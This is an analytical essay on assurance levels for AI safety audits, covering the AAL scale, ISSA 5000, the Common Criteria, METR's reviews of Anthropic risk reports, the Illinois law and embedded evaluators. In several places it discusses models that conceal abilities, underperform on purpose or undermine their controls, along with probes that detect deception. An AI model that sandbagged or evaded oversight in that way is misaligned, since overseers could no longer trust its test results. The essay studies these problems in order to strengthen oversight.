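- Boundary mismatch: the chatbot's public interface is secure, but the storage for the model's weights is not. A thief could run a stolen copy without any of the safeguards the auditor tested.

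An audit of one system may reveal little about a large portfolio. Suppose the developer runs ten systems, and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of a serious undiscovered weakness. The chance that at least one has such a weakness is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18.3 per cent. An audit that establishes that one system has no such weakness reduces this to 16.6 per cent. In practice, systems often share a model and a safety team, so a good result for one is some evidence about the rest, unless the developer picked its safest system for the audit.

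For this reason, the paper recommends that auditors at the higher levels examine computing hardware and governance as well as models. Records of computing use could reveal a large training run that the developer did not disclose. Interviews could show that staff routinely skip a step that the release policy requires.

Sustainability assurance rules partly address the same problem by requiring an assurer who checks a group's emissions to determine, even for limited assurance, that the total includes every entity the criteria require. An AAL-1 auditor has no such duty regarding the developer's other systems.

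### Comparing AALs with limited and reasonable assurance

AAL-1 and the lower level in ISSA 5000 are both called "limited assurance", but an engagement could meet one description and not the other. *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges that AAL-1 work would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields, and accountants don't call limited assurance an audit either.

A more important difference is how auditors handle possible dishonesty. AAL-1 auditors take the company's statements largely at face value and, according to the paper, cannot detect intentional concealment. An assurer at the limited level can also miss a well-hidden lie, but ISSA 5000 requires it to consider the risk of fraud, so it cannot assume from the start that the company is honest.

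In another respect, AAL-1 can be more demanding than limited assurance, because the auditor runs its own tests on the model. An assurer giving limited assurance on emissions may do little more than question staff and compare totals.

When an evaluator runs its own tests and reports the results, its work resembles a direct engagement, which ISSA 5000 does not cover. When an AAL-2 auditor repeats a sample of the developer's tests, its work is much closer to attestation. The two kinds of work also differ in who chooses the criteria. The company is responsible for them in an attestation engagement, but *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors be able to set their own metrics.

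The AALs also combine how much of the company the auditor covers with how sure the auditor is of its conclusion. ISSA 5000 keeps these separate, so the dairy group can get reasonable assurance on a single emissions figure. Equally strong assurance on a single AI test score has no obvious place on the AAL scale, where greater confidence comes with a wider examination of the company.

Where reasonable assurance would fall on the AAL scale therefore depends on the claim. In the paper's sample conclusion for AAL-2, the auditor reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. This is a positive statement based on direct evidence, as in reasonable assurance. But AAL-2 auditors assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. An assurer giving reasonable assurance cannot assume this, because it must always treat management override as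 a high fraud risk. For a narrow claim, such as a test score or compliance with a release procedure, reasonable assurance would probably require AAL-2 work plus specific procedures against fraud.

AAL-3 is the closest match to reasonable assurance for a claim about the risk from the whole company. The paper describes AAL-3 conclusions as "highly likely to be true", which is similar to the high but not absolute confidence of reasonable assurance. The claim would still need suitable criteria, which access cannot supply. AAL-4 has no counterpart in ISSA 5000, because AAL-4 is meant to expose a company or country that is using large resources to cheat.

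The names could also cause confusion. An investor who knows that "moderate" is the lower level of assurance in AA1000AS could mistake an AAL-2 audit for a light review.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

The best-documented outside checks so far are METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. *Frontier AI Auditing* counts one of them, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), among the first AAL-1 audits. Anthropic claimed that the risk of sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was "very low but not negligible", where sabotage means actions that the models take on their own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR saw both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so it could judge what the public version left out, and it agreed with Anthropic's assessment.

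A later review was more critical. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research and development was very low. METR began its official review on 6 March and delivered the final text on 27 April. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists the non-public material METR used, including Anthropic's internal review of the report, some results from the company's monitoring for faster AI progress, and the questions from a staff survey.

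Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work that the tests could no longer measure its limits. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on its survey of 16 employees, which asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

The survey's lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Every employee could have chosen it while believing the chance was 40 per cent, which is not very low. METR recommended adding an option below 1 per cent. It also noted that the survey's title and wording hinted at the expected result, and that Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk.

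Five of the 16 participants at first gave such an answer. After the follow-up, Anthropic wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) treated this as a significant issue in its summary of the original review, because Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR removed the point from its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

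METR also questioned two steps in Anthropic's reasoning. Without giving an argument, Anthropic treated AI research as an early indicator for other dangerous fields, such as biology. It also considered only full automation. But if models did all the engineering and experiments while people still chose the direction, progress could speed up enormously and bring many of the same dangers.

The table shows METR's verdict on three of the main claims, in shortened form.

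| Anthropic's claim | METR's view of the reasoning | Does METR agree? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Yes |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from such automation is very low | Significant issues | Yes |

METR agreed with the final claim because of evidence from outside the risk report. Its own tests supported the claim, and the public had used the model for months without credible reports that it had largely automated a dangerous field of science. With only the report's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed.

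A standard assurance conclusion could hide the useful difference between METR's two answers. An assurer may rely on outside evidence, so it might give a clean conclusion on a figure the company had supported badly. ISSA 5000 limits this by requiring management to have a reasonable basis for its information before the engagement begins, and Anthropic's survey might have failed that condition. METR's "yes" is also not a conclusion against criteria, because Anthropic had not defined "very low" in a way METR could test.

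METR published its reviews of the original and the expected revision, so readers can see which faults it found before Anthropic responded. In ordinary assurance, a company corrects an error before the assurer signs, and the public usually doesn't hear of it.

However, Anthropic could have redacted sensitive material or vetoed publication of the whole review, though it did neither. Even an unused veto is a problem, because readers cannot tell how many critical reviews a developer has blocked. Anthropic reduced this problem by letting METR say publicly from the start that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if it had never appeared.

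### Reviews that start from the risk

In those reviews, METR responded to an argument that Anthropic had written. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is closer to a direct engagement, because METR built its own assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In this pilot, which covered 16 February to 16 March 2026, METR assessed whether AI agents used inside the companies might deliberately cause harm there.

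According to METR's summary, reposted in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies let METR test internal models and read the models' chain of thought, the working notes a model writes before answering. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public evidence could appear in the public version, but had no editorial control.

METR also stated that, except where the report notes otherwise, the companies had not removed anything important to its conclusions. Readers can tell from this statement how much the redactions matter, and other reviewers could easily adopt it.

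Access can be much shorter after an accident. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack, two of them from METR, first had two days on site and eventually six. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than human researchers. They disclosed this in their report, so readers could adjust their confidence. No AAL describes such an investigation well, because the team had deep access to some records but very little time.

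### Illinois: a yearly audit with no stated level

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) describe the Act's audit requirement as a significant step beyond the laws of California and New York. The requirement applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including affiliates' revenue. A $1 million AAL-2 audit would cost a company just above the revenue threshold about 0.2 per cent of its revenue.

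From 1 January 2028, these developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a risk that one incident of certain kinds will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. From the same date, the developers must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with Section 10, which contains the framework requirement.

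The auditor must have access to relevant technical expertise. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer must provide all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. However, the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. Without copies, the auditor may later struggle to show another expert or a court what it based its conclusion on.

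The auditor's report must cover:

- whether the developer "substantially complied" with Section 10
- any material deviations, with the reasons for them
- the developer's internal controls, in detail
- the audit's methods and the kind of information the auditor reviewed
- the people involved, their conflicts of interest and the lead auditor's signature.

The Act does not name a level of assurance. It requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", a phrase that Americans normally use for audits of financial statements. Those audits provide reasonable assurance, and the detailed assessment of controls also suggests that level. But an auditor could argue that best practice in AI currently means a few weeks of work at AAL-1. Two auditors could sign the same sentence about substantial compliance after very different amounts of work, and readers could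 tell the difference only from the section on methods.

The word "substantially" avoids a weakness of the EU platform audits, in which a single breach makes the overall opinion negative. But the Act sets no threshold, so if a developer followed its framework for eleven models and skipped the safety review for the twelfth, one auditor might consider that substantial compliance and another might not. The duty to describe material deviations helps, because the public would at least learn about the twelfth model.

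The audit may cover more than the framework. Section 10 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except in good faith and on reasonable grounds. On a literal reading, the auditor has to consider compliance with this rule too. It might have to ask what grounds the developer had for a claim such as "the risk is low", though it would not have to decide whether the claim is true.

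Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may redact trade secrets and information that could endanger security, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can. Section 10 gives state officials access only to a redacted version, although another part of the Act implies that they may hold an unredacted one. Regulators may therefore have trouble judging whether the auditor did enough work.

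Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act. The penalty is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins (2026). The maximum for a first violation is no more than the estimated price of one AAL-2 audit, so developers may worry more about the published findings than about the fine.

### The White House accord and evaluators inside the companies

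In September 2026, AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes it as a pledge to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators". OpenAI describes its commitment as "independent assessments of our safety controls", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Neither description specifies a level of assurance or a minimum amount of work, so either a year-long audit of a whole company or a single test by an evaluator would satisfy Anthropic's.

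Some developers had promised more that month. Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains what such evaluators could add. Outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release, when the company's staff may already have used it for months. The danger can also depend as much on the company's monitoring as on the model. Apollo argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo had an interest in this argument because it wanted to become an embedded evaluator, but its point about timing is valid regardless.

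More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on 18 September. They want evaluators to keep full editorial control, disclose the terms of their access, and do no other significant business with the developers. They also want each developer to use several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements. An investor would learn more from published disagreements than from a joint statement that hid them.

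Anthropic went first. By 15 October, six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR still has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly challenge, but it can no longer veto METR's findings. These terms are clearly better than those of the spring review.

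Other evaluators have weaker rights. Anthropic is developing three tiers of evaluators, and those in the lowest need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in that tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees Anthropic, may also request an outside review of the report, but had not done so when the report came out (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*).

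OpenAI announced four evaluators on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Evaluator | Work at OpenAI | Main limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months, examining whether models try to undermine their own controls | OpenAI approves which staff they may talk to, and can withhold information for security or commercial reasons |
| Transluce | Six weeks on site, reviewing OpenAI's own tests of how models behave after training | Models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
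| METR | Two assessments, of alignment and of monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the alignment assessment METR had proposed |
| Goodfire | Analysing models during training to find and correct unwanted behaviour | Works primarily for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings |

Goodfire's task is the furthest from assurance, since its work is mainly for OpenAI's own staff and helps to improve the models. Transluce checks the scope and quality of tests that OpenAI has run, which makes its task the closest to attestation.

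Critics objected that the evaluators have less access than an employee would. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that they cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to staff. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports both views. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, argues that OpenAI cannot call the work independent when it has so much say over the scope. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the pilots fall short of Altman's pledge.

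The restriction on staff interviews probably damages the evidence most. An assurer tests managers' claims by asking the people who do the work, but an OpenAI employee who knows about a skipped test may not be on the approved list. According to the HeadTopics report, if such an employee approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Some employees would stay silent rather than have OpenAI involved.

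These arrangements don't correspond exactly to levels on the AAL scale. Transluce's six weeks match the length of an AAL-1 audit, but Transluce can see internal material that AAL-1 auditors ordinarily would not. METR's work at Anthropic has most of the access of AAL-2 and some features of AAL-3, but an AAL-3 auditor could also examine the model's architecture and anything else it chose.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators start from a developer's specific safety claims and try to verify or refute them. This would bring embedded evaluation closer to attestation and make it clearer what a finding covers. In its OpenAI pilot, Apollo will examine four questions, including whether training rewards models for undermining their controls and whether anyone would detect the relevant reasoning. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*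 (2026), OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. If the four-month pilot began with the announcement, it will end in March 2027, and Apollo can then disclose whether it needed to interview people it couldn't reach because of the approved list of interviewees.

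## Designing a graded assurance scheme for AI safety claims

A graded scheme for AI safety claims would assign a level of assurance to each conclusion and specify the work an assurer must do to reach that level. Readers could then distinguish a conclusion based on three days of testing from one based on six weeks.

The specification below is an original proposal that borrows from ISSA 5000 and *Frontier AI Auditing*. No standard-setter has adopted it, and nobody has tried it on a real developer. It uses two levels of assurance, limited and reasonable. The levels for claims A to D are judgements, each listed with the evidence that would change it.

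### A level for each claim

The scheme grades individual claims instead of models or companies. One safety report can contain a test score with complete logs and a forecast with no track record, and a single grade for both would be wrong for at least one.

A developer could submit only its easiest claims for assurance, so it must list every safety claim in the report and mark each one "reasonable", "limited" or "none". The list should cover at least the kinds of claim in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026). These concern dangerous capabilities, whether a model has crossed a threshold, whether safeguards are adequate, whether testing was sufficient for release, how much risk remains, and whether a worrying capability is absent under stated tests. If the developer makes no claim of a particular kind, it must say so.

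The developer must also list its models, including those it uses only internally, and show which claims apply to each. The assurer compares this list with records of computing use, even for limited assurance. Otherwise readers could see a good result for the chatbot without learning that an internal model was untested.

A claim can receive an assurance level only if there are suitable criteria for assessing it. The developer must register these criteria before testing, so that it cannot choose the pass mark after seeing the results.

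### The same access at both levels

Under the AALs, auditors get more access at each higher level. This scheme instead follows ISSA 5000, which gives the assurer the same right of access at both levels but requires different amounts of work. Assurers who could only send prompts to a model could not investigate problems they noticed.

| | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
| --- | --- | --- |
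| Right of access | All relevant records, staff of the assurer's choice, and model versions without safeguards | Same |
| Which model the developer tested | Compare version and settings with release records | Also confirm by technical means that it matches the deployed model |
| Test results | Rerun a sample that the assurer chooses | Rerun enough to detect a material error |
| Missing results | Compare the number of reported runs with computing records | Trace individual runs from computing records to the report |
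| Staff | Interview the people who ran the tests | Also interview, in private, people who could contradict them |
| Dishonesty | Consider the risk and ask about it | Assume that managers could override controls, and test for it |
| Published description of the work | Hours, access, procedures and important omissions | Same |

The last row differs from ISSA 5000, which requires a summary of the work only for limited assurance. AI assurers have no common practice that readers could take for granted, so readers need the summary at both levels. The scheme sets no minimum number of hours, because assuring a single test score may take far fewer hours than assuring a release procedure.

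Assurers can work on the developer's premises to protect its secrets, but the developer must not watch their tests or train models on their questions. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests adding markers called "canary data" to the questions to help detect whether a model has been trained on those questions.

### What triggers further work

At either level, the assurer must investigate further if:

- a rerun differs from the published result by more than a limit set in advance
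- computing records show a test run that the developer did not report
- the model seems to have recognised a test or held back its abilities
- a member of staff contradicts the written record
- the developer refuses access to something relevant.

The assurer can stop when it has settled the matter or established that it is unable to. If a company refuses access without adequate justification, *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors draw "adverse inferences", meaning that they treat the refusal as a bad sign. This scheme is milder, because a refusal can have an innocent reason, such as export-control law, and so does not prove a failure. The assurer names the kind of record that the developer withheld, and cannot give a clean conclusion if the missing evidence could be material.

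### Wording and expiry

Each conclusion must name the claim, assurance level, criteria, model version and date, and include a sentence comparing limited and reasonable assurance. A limited-assurance conclusion must also state what the work could easily have missed. A developer that quotes a conclusion in its advertising must include the level and date, since readers otherwise tend to assume more checking than took place.

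A conclusion about a past event, such as a test score, doesn't expire but applies only to the specified model version and date. A conclusion about what a model can do lapses if the developer retrains the model, gives it new tools, weakens its safeguards or opens it to a wider group of users. It also lapses after six months, an initial limit to be revised with experience.

Automatic expiry can discourage fixes. Under the Common Criteria, an international system for certifying the security of IT products, a certificate covers one exact version. Patel (2026), in *SoK*, describes how customers must therefore choose between installing a security patch, which leaves them with an uncertified version, and keeping the certified version with a known weakness. If every safety fix cancelled an AI assurance conclusion, developers would likewise have a reason to delay fixes. A change that only strengthens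 safeguards should therefore put the conclusion "under review" for up to 30 days, while the assurer checks whether it still holds.

A public web page would list each conclusion as current, under review or lapsed. According to Patel, a Common Criteria certificate stays the same when a customer changes the product's settings, so it doesn't show whether its conclusion still applies.

### Inspecting the assurers

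A public body independent of developers and assurers would license the assurers, inspect their work and withdraw licences. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a similar body, modelled on the one that oversees auditors of listed companies in the United States. The paper also suggests having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access as the first. Repeating every engagement would be too expensive, but the body could select some at random to be repeated.

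Outsiders need a way to challenge bad assurance work. Ross Anderson's *System Evaluation and Assurance*, a textbook chapter from the late 2000s, recounts how he and his colleagues found that certified card payment terminals were insecure. Visa refused to withdraw its certification, and the British government replied that the evaluation had not been registered with it.

Inspectors could also estimate how many errors assurers miss. Anderson describes a method from software testing in which someone adds errors and counts how many the testers find. Suppose inspectors, with the developer's help, remove 20 failed tests from the copy of the logs that the assurer will see. The assurer notices 14 of these omissions and finds 7 genuine ones. If genuine omissions are as easy to find as planted ones, the assurer finds 70 per cent of them, so there were about 10 in total and about 3 remain undetected.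 Anderson warns that reality is almost always worse than this estimate, because the unknown errors may be harder to find.

To test whether assurers can find hidden abilities, inspectors could give them a model trained to conceal one. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) describes a similar blind exercise, in which teams with tools for examining a model's internal workings were better at uncovering hidden objectives. Readers could use published detection rates to judge how much to trust a clean conclusion, which they cannot do from the words "limited" and "reasonable" alone.

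### One safety report, graded

Suppose a developer publishes a safety report on version 4.1 of its model on 1 March 2027. The report contains claims A to D, and the assurer has had all the access described above. The table gives the highest level the evidence could support for each claim.

| Claim | Level | Model conclusion | Conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A. The model scored 41% on a biology test | Reasonable | "In our opinion, the developer reported the score of 41%, an average of five runs, in all material respects in accordance with the published test conditions." | Version 4.1 with the stated prompts and tools, tested in February 2027 |
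| B. The developer followed its release procedure | Reasonable | "In our opinion, the developer followed its release procedure for version 4.1 in all material respects. We did not assess whether the procedure is adequate." | This release, under version 3 of the safety framework |
| C. The model does not reach threshold T | Limited | "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that version 4.1 reaches threshold T under the published rule. We could have missed abilities that the model concealed or that testers did not know how to bring out." | Lapses after a listed change to the model or its users, and on 1 September 2027 at the latest |
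| D. The risk of catastrophe is low | None on the risk; reasonable on the method; limited on the assumptions | "In our opinion, the developer followed its published method in all material respects. Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that its assumptions are not a reasonable basis for the estimate. We give no conclusion on whether the risk is low." | Lapses with claim C, or earlier if a main assumption proves wrong |

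The biology test in Claim A has 400 questions, and the developer's framework requires stronger safeguards at a score of 45%. An error of four points could therefore change a reader's view, so the assurer sets materiality at that level and investigates any difference above two points.

The model's answers vary between runs. At an average score of 41%, chance typically moves the score of a single run by up to about 2.5 points, and the average of five runs by up to 1.1. The assurer therefore reruns the test five times, and adds more runs if the difference is close to the limit. It also searches the computing records for runs that the developer left out, since a developer could run the test 20 times and publish the average of the five lowest scores.

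Reasonable assurance is possible because the test has already happened and the assurer can repeat it. The conclusion would be correct even if the model had deliberately scored below its ability, because it concerns only the score. If the developer had deleted the logs or could not show which version it tested, the assurer could not give a clean conclusion at either level of assurance.

For Claim B, the assurer takes the release time from the deployment system and checks that the record of each required step predates the release. It examines file histories for backdated approvals, reads messages about the release, and privately asks the people who signed the approvals whether anyone pressed them to skip a step.

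This level depends on the procedure leaving good records. If managers made the important decisions by telephone, or the developer withheld its correspondence with its lawyers, the assurer might have to qualify its opinion. A vague step such as "appropriate testing" would carry the label "none" until the developer defined it.

*Claim C.* Suppose the registered criteria apply the ten-point limit from the invented novice trial to the upper end of the margin of error. The measured difference is again four points, and individual results have a standard deviation of 30 points. The one-sided 95 per cent upper bound is 11 points with 100 people in each group, so the model fails, but 9.7 points with 150 in each group, so it passes.

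The assurer could give reasonable assurance on that trial result. Claim C is broader because it concerns what the model can do in other people's hands. Seth and Sankarapu argue that a model that hides a property during testing produces the same test record as a model that lacks it. They accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for establishing narrow limits on capability. Limited assurance on Claim C may therefore be justified if the assurer also has a separate team try to elicit the ability with the model's safeguards removed.

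Better ways to detect concealment could raise the level of assurance. Seth and Sankarapu cite research on linear probes, simple detectors that read a model's internal activity. In test scenarios, the probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses, with false alarms on 1 per cent of honest ones. An assurer that checked 10,000 honest responses would have about 100 false alarms to resolve. If probes performed this well on concealing models that the assurer had never seen, claim C might qualify for reasonable assurance. Claim C should get no assurance at all if outsiders repeatedly found dangerous abilities after assurers had issued clean limited-assurance conclusions.

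For Claim D, the assurer recalculates the estimate, traces its inputs to their sources and compares its assumptions with the developer's internal forecasts. The assurer also asks outside experts whether the method leaves out any important routes to a catastrophe. These procedures don't establish that the risk is low, because there are still no criteria for judging that claim.

The developer could instead make a comparative claim, such as that a model is at least as safe as its predecessor on stated tests. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) calls this a "marginal" claim. An assurer could check it, but small declines in safety can add up. If the tests cannot detect a 5 per cent increase in risk per version, risk could rise by 63 per cent over ten versions without any comparison failing.

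Limited assurance on the risk itself would become defensible if a regulator defined an acceptable level of risk and developers' methods had a record of accurate forecasts. Developers could start by forecasting more frequent events, such as how often users get past a safeguard each month. Accurate forecasts of these events would not prove that the methods work for catastrophes, but they would be better evidence than exists now.

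### Common Criteria's seven levels

The Common Criteria use a longer scale to grade evaluations. A manufacturer writes a "security target", which lists its security claims and defines which part of the product the evaluation covers. A licensed laboratory checks the product against this document, and a national authority reviews the laboratory's work. *Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria* (2022) counts 31 member organisations in the recognition arrangement in March 2021, of which 17 could issue certificates.

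The seven Evaluation Assurance Levels run from EAL1, which requires only functional testing, to EAL7, which also requires mathematical proof that the design meets its specification. The levels in between add more design documents, more thorough testing and stricter checks on how the manufacturer develops the product. When Anderson wrote, EAL4 was the highest level that commercial products commonly reached.

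A product certified at a higher level has passed a more demanding evaluation but is not necessarily more secure. Anderson compares three "protection profiles" (standard sets of requirements for a type of product). He considers one thorough and the other two poor, yet all three call for evaluation at EAL4 with additions. He also reports that Windows and Linux received certificates in very restricted configurations, typically without a network connection, which a buyer could not tell from the level alone.

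*sec-certs* (2023), an analysis of more than 5,000 certificates, compared products' assurance levels with their publicly reported vulnerabilities. It found almost no correlation between a product's level and its number of vulnerabilities (−0.02, not statistically significant). Products with higher levels had less severe vulnerabilities on average (a correlation of −0.28). But the highest levels are practical mainly for small, simple products, so the severity result does not show that stricter evaluation made products safer. The analysis also left out smartcards, whose makers rarely use the public database.

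One critic complained in Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007) that evaluators at the lower Common Criteria levels were testing "the paperwork". That seems exaggerated, since even the lowest level, EAL1, requires functional testing. A more practical problem is that a manufacturer has little reason to buy a higher level than its competitors, as an expert told Jackson for *The Common Criteria* (2007).

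Countries have used the levels differently. European protection profiles let customers select a level, while American ones fix the requirements for each type of product, according to *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019). Patel reports that the United States has since retired the levels and evaluates every product in a category against the same profile.

AI assurance could benefit more from these profiles than from the seven levels. A profile for claims about biological weapons could set the type of trial, the decision rule and the minimum effort required to bring out a model's abilities. Developers could then no longer choose easier criteria for themselves, and readers could compare results across developers.

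### Choosing between the designs

The table gives the best case for each design and its main weakness for AI safety claims.

| Design | Best case | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two levels | Assurers already have standards and training for them, and readers have only one distinction to learn | Limited assurance covers a wide range of work |
| Four levels (AALs) | They show whether an auditor could detect deliberate deception, which matters for treaties and other very high stakes | They combine breadth, access and confidence in one grade |
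| Seven levels (Common Criteria) | Each level adds specified tasks, and many countries recognise the certificates | Readers can mistake a demanding evaluation for a secure product |
| Findings only | Readers see what the reviewer did and found, without a grade that hides disagreements | Nobody takes responsibility for whether the work was sufficient |

Accountants produce findings-only reports in agreed-upon procedures engagements, where they carry out a list of procedures and report the results without a conclusion. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how useful detailed findings can be, although METR also gave its own views. Patel notes that Common Criteria certificates reduce everything the evaluator learned to the single word "certified". Findings alone suit specialists, but a hospital choosing a model may not know whether 40 clean findings are enough.

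*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) offers a different four-step scale. Its lowest rating means the evaluator had inadequate access, and the next means the system fell short of basic industry expectations. The weakest stage of the system's life cycle determines the overall rating, so a developer cannot improve its rating by hiding its worst records. However, the scale mixes how well the evaluator checked the system with how well the system did, and one weak area decides the overall result, as in the EU's platform audits.

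The proposed scheme combines two assurance levels with a published list of findings for each claim, so readers get a short answer and specialists can check the findings behind it. Two levels are also safer than four because some readers in experiments confused even two. If experiments showed that customers and policymakers could use four levels correctly, the case for the AALs would be much stronger. Governments that wanted to verify a treaty would need something like AAL-4 in any case.

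### If a low level gives false comfort

A developer could advertise limited assurance on claim C as proof that its model is safe. The scheme makes this harder by requiring the conclusion to state the level of assurance and the possible blind spots. It also rules out assurance at any level for claims without criteria, so a developer could not get limited assurance that "the risk is low".

These rules may not be enough, so before using the scheme, a regulator should show readers the conclusion on claim C and ask them to estimate the chance that the model has the capability. If the conclusion makes readers much more confident than the assurers' detection rates justify, and rewording it doesn't fix this, the assurer should publish its findings on claim C without a conclusion.

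### If lawmakers repeal the higher level

The EU dropped its planned move to reasonable assurance before it took effect, so this scheme makes no general promise to raise the level later. Claims A and B would get reasonable assurance from the first year, because the evidence can already support it. Claim C would stay at limited assurance until assurers had better methods, with no set date for raising it.

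Lawmakers could still repeal the whole scheme, but they would be removing checks that readers already used. Customers could also keep some of those checks in place through contracts. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that governments require audits when they buy AI for areas such as health and defence, and a hospital could ask for the same audits without a law.

### If models change faster than audits finish

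If an audit takes twelve weeks and a developer releases a new version every six, the auditor's conclusion would be two versions out of date when published.

Much of the work need not be repeated for each version. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes checking slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, reviewing major events when they happen, and monitoring fast-changing systems automatically. For claim A, the assurer could examine the testing system once and then rerun the test on each new version within days. For claim B, the assurer could check approvals as the developer records them.

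Claim C is harder, because a trial with 300 novices cannot take place every six weeks. The assurer could choose a set of quick tests in advance and run them on each new version. If the scores stayed within a narrow range around those for version 4.1, a short review might support a new limited conclusion, with the original trial cited as its main evidence. If they rose above that range, the new version would carry the label "none" until another trial was complete. A developer that did not want to release a model with that label would have to wait.
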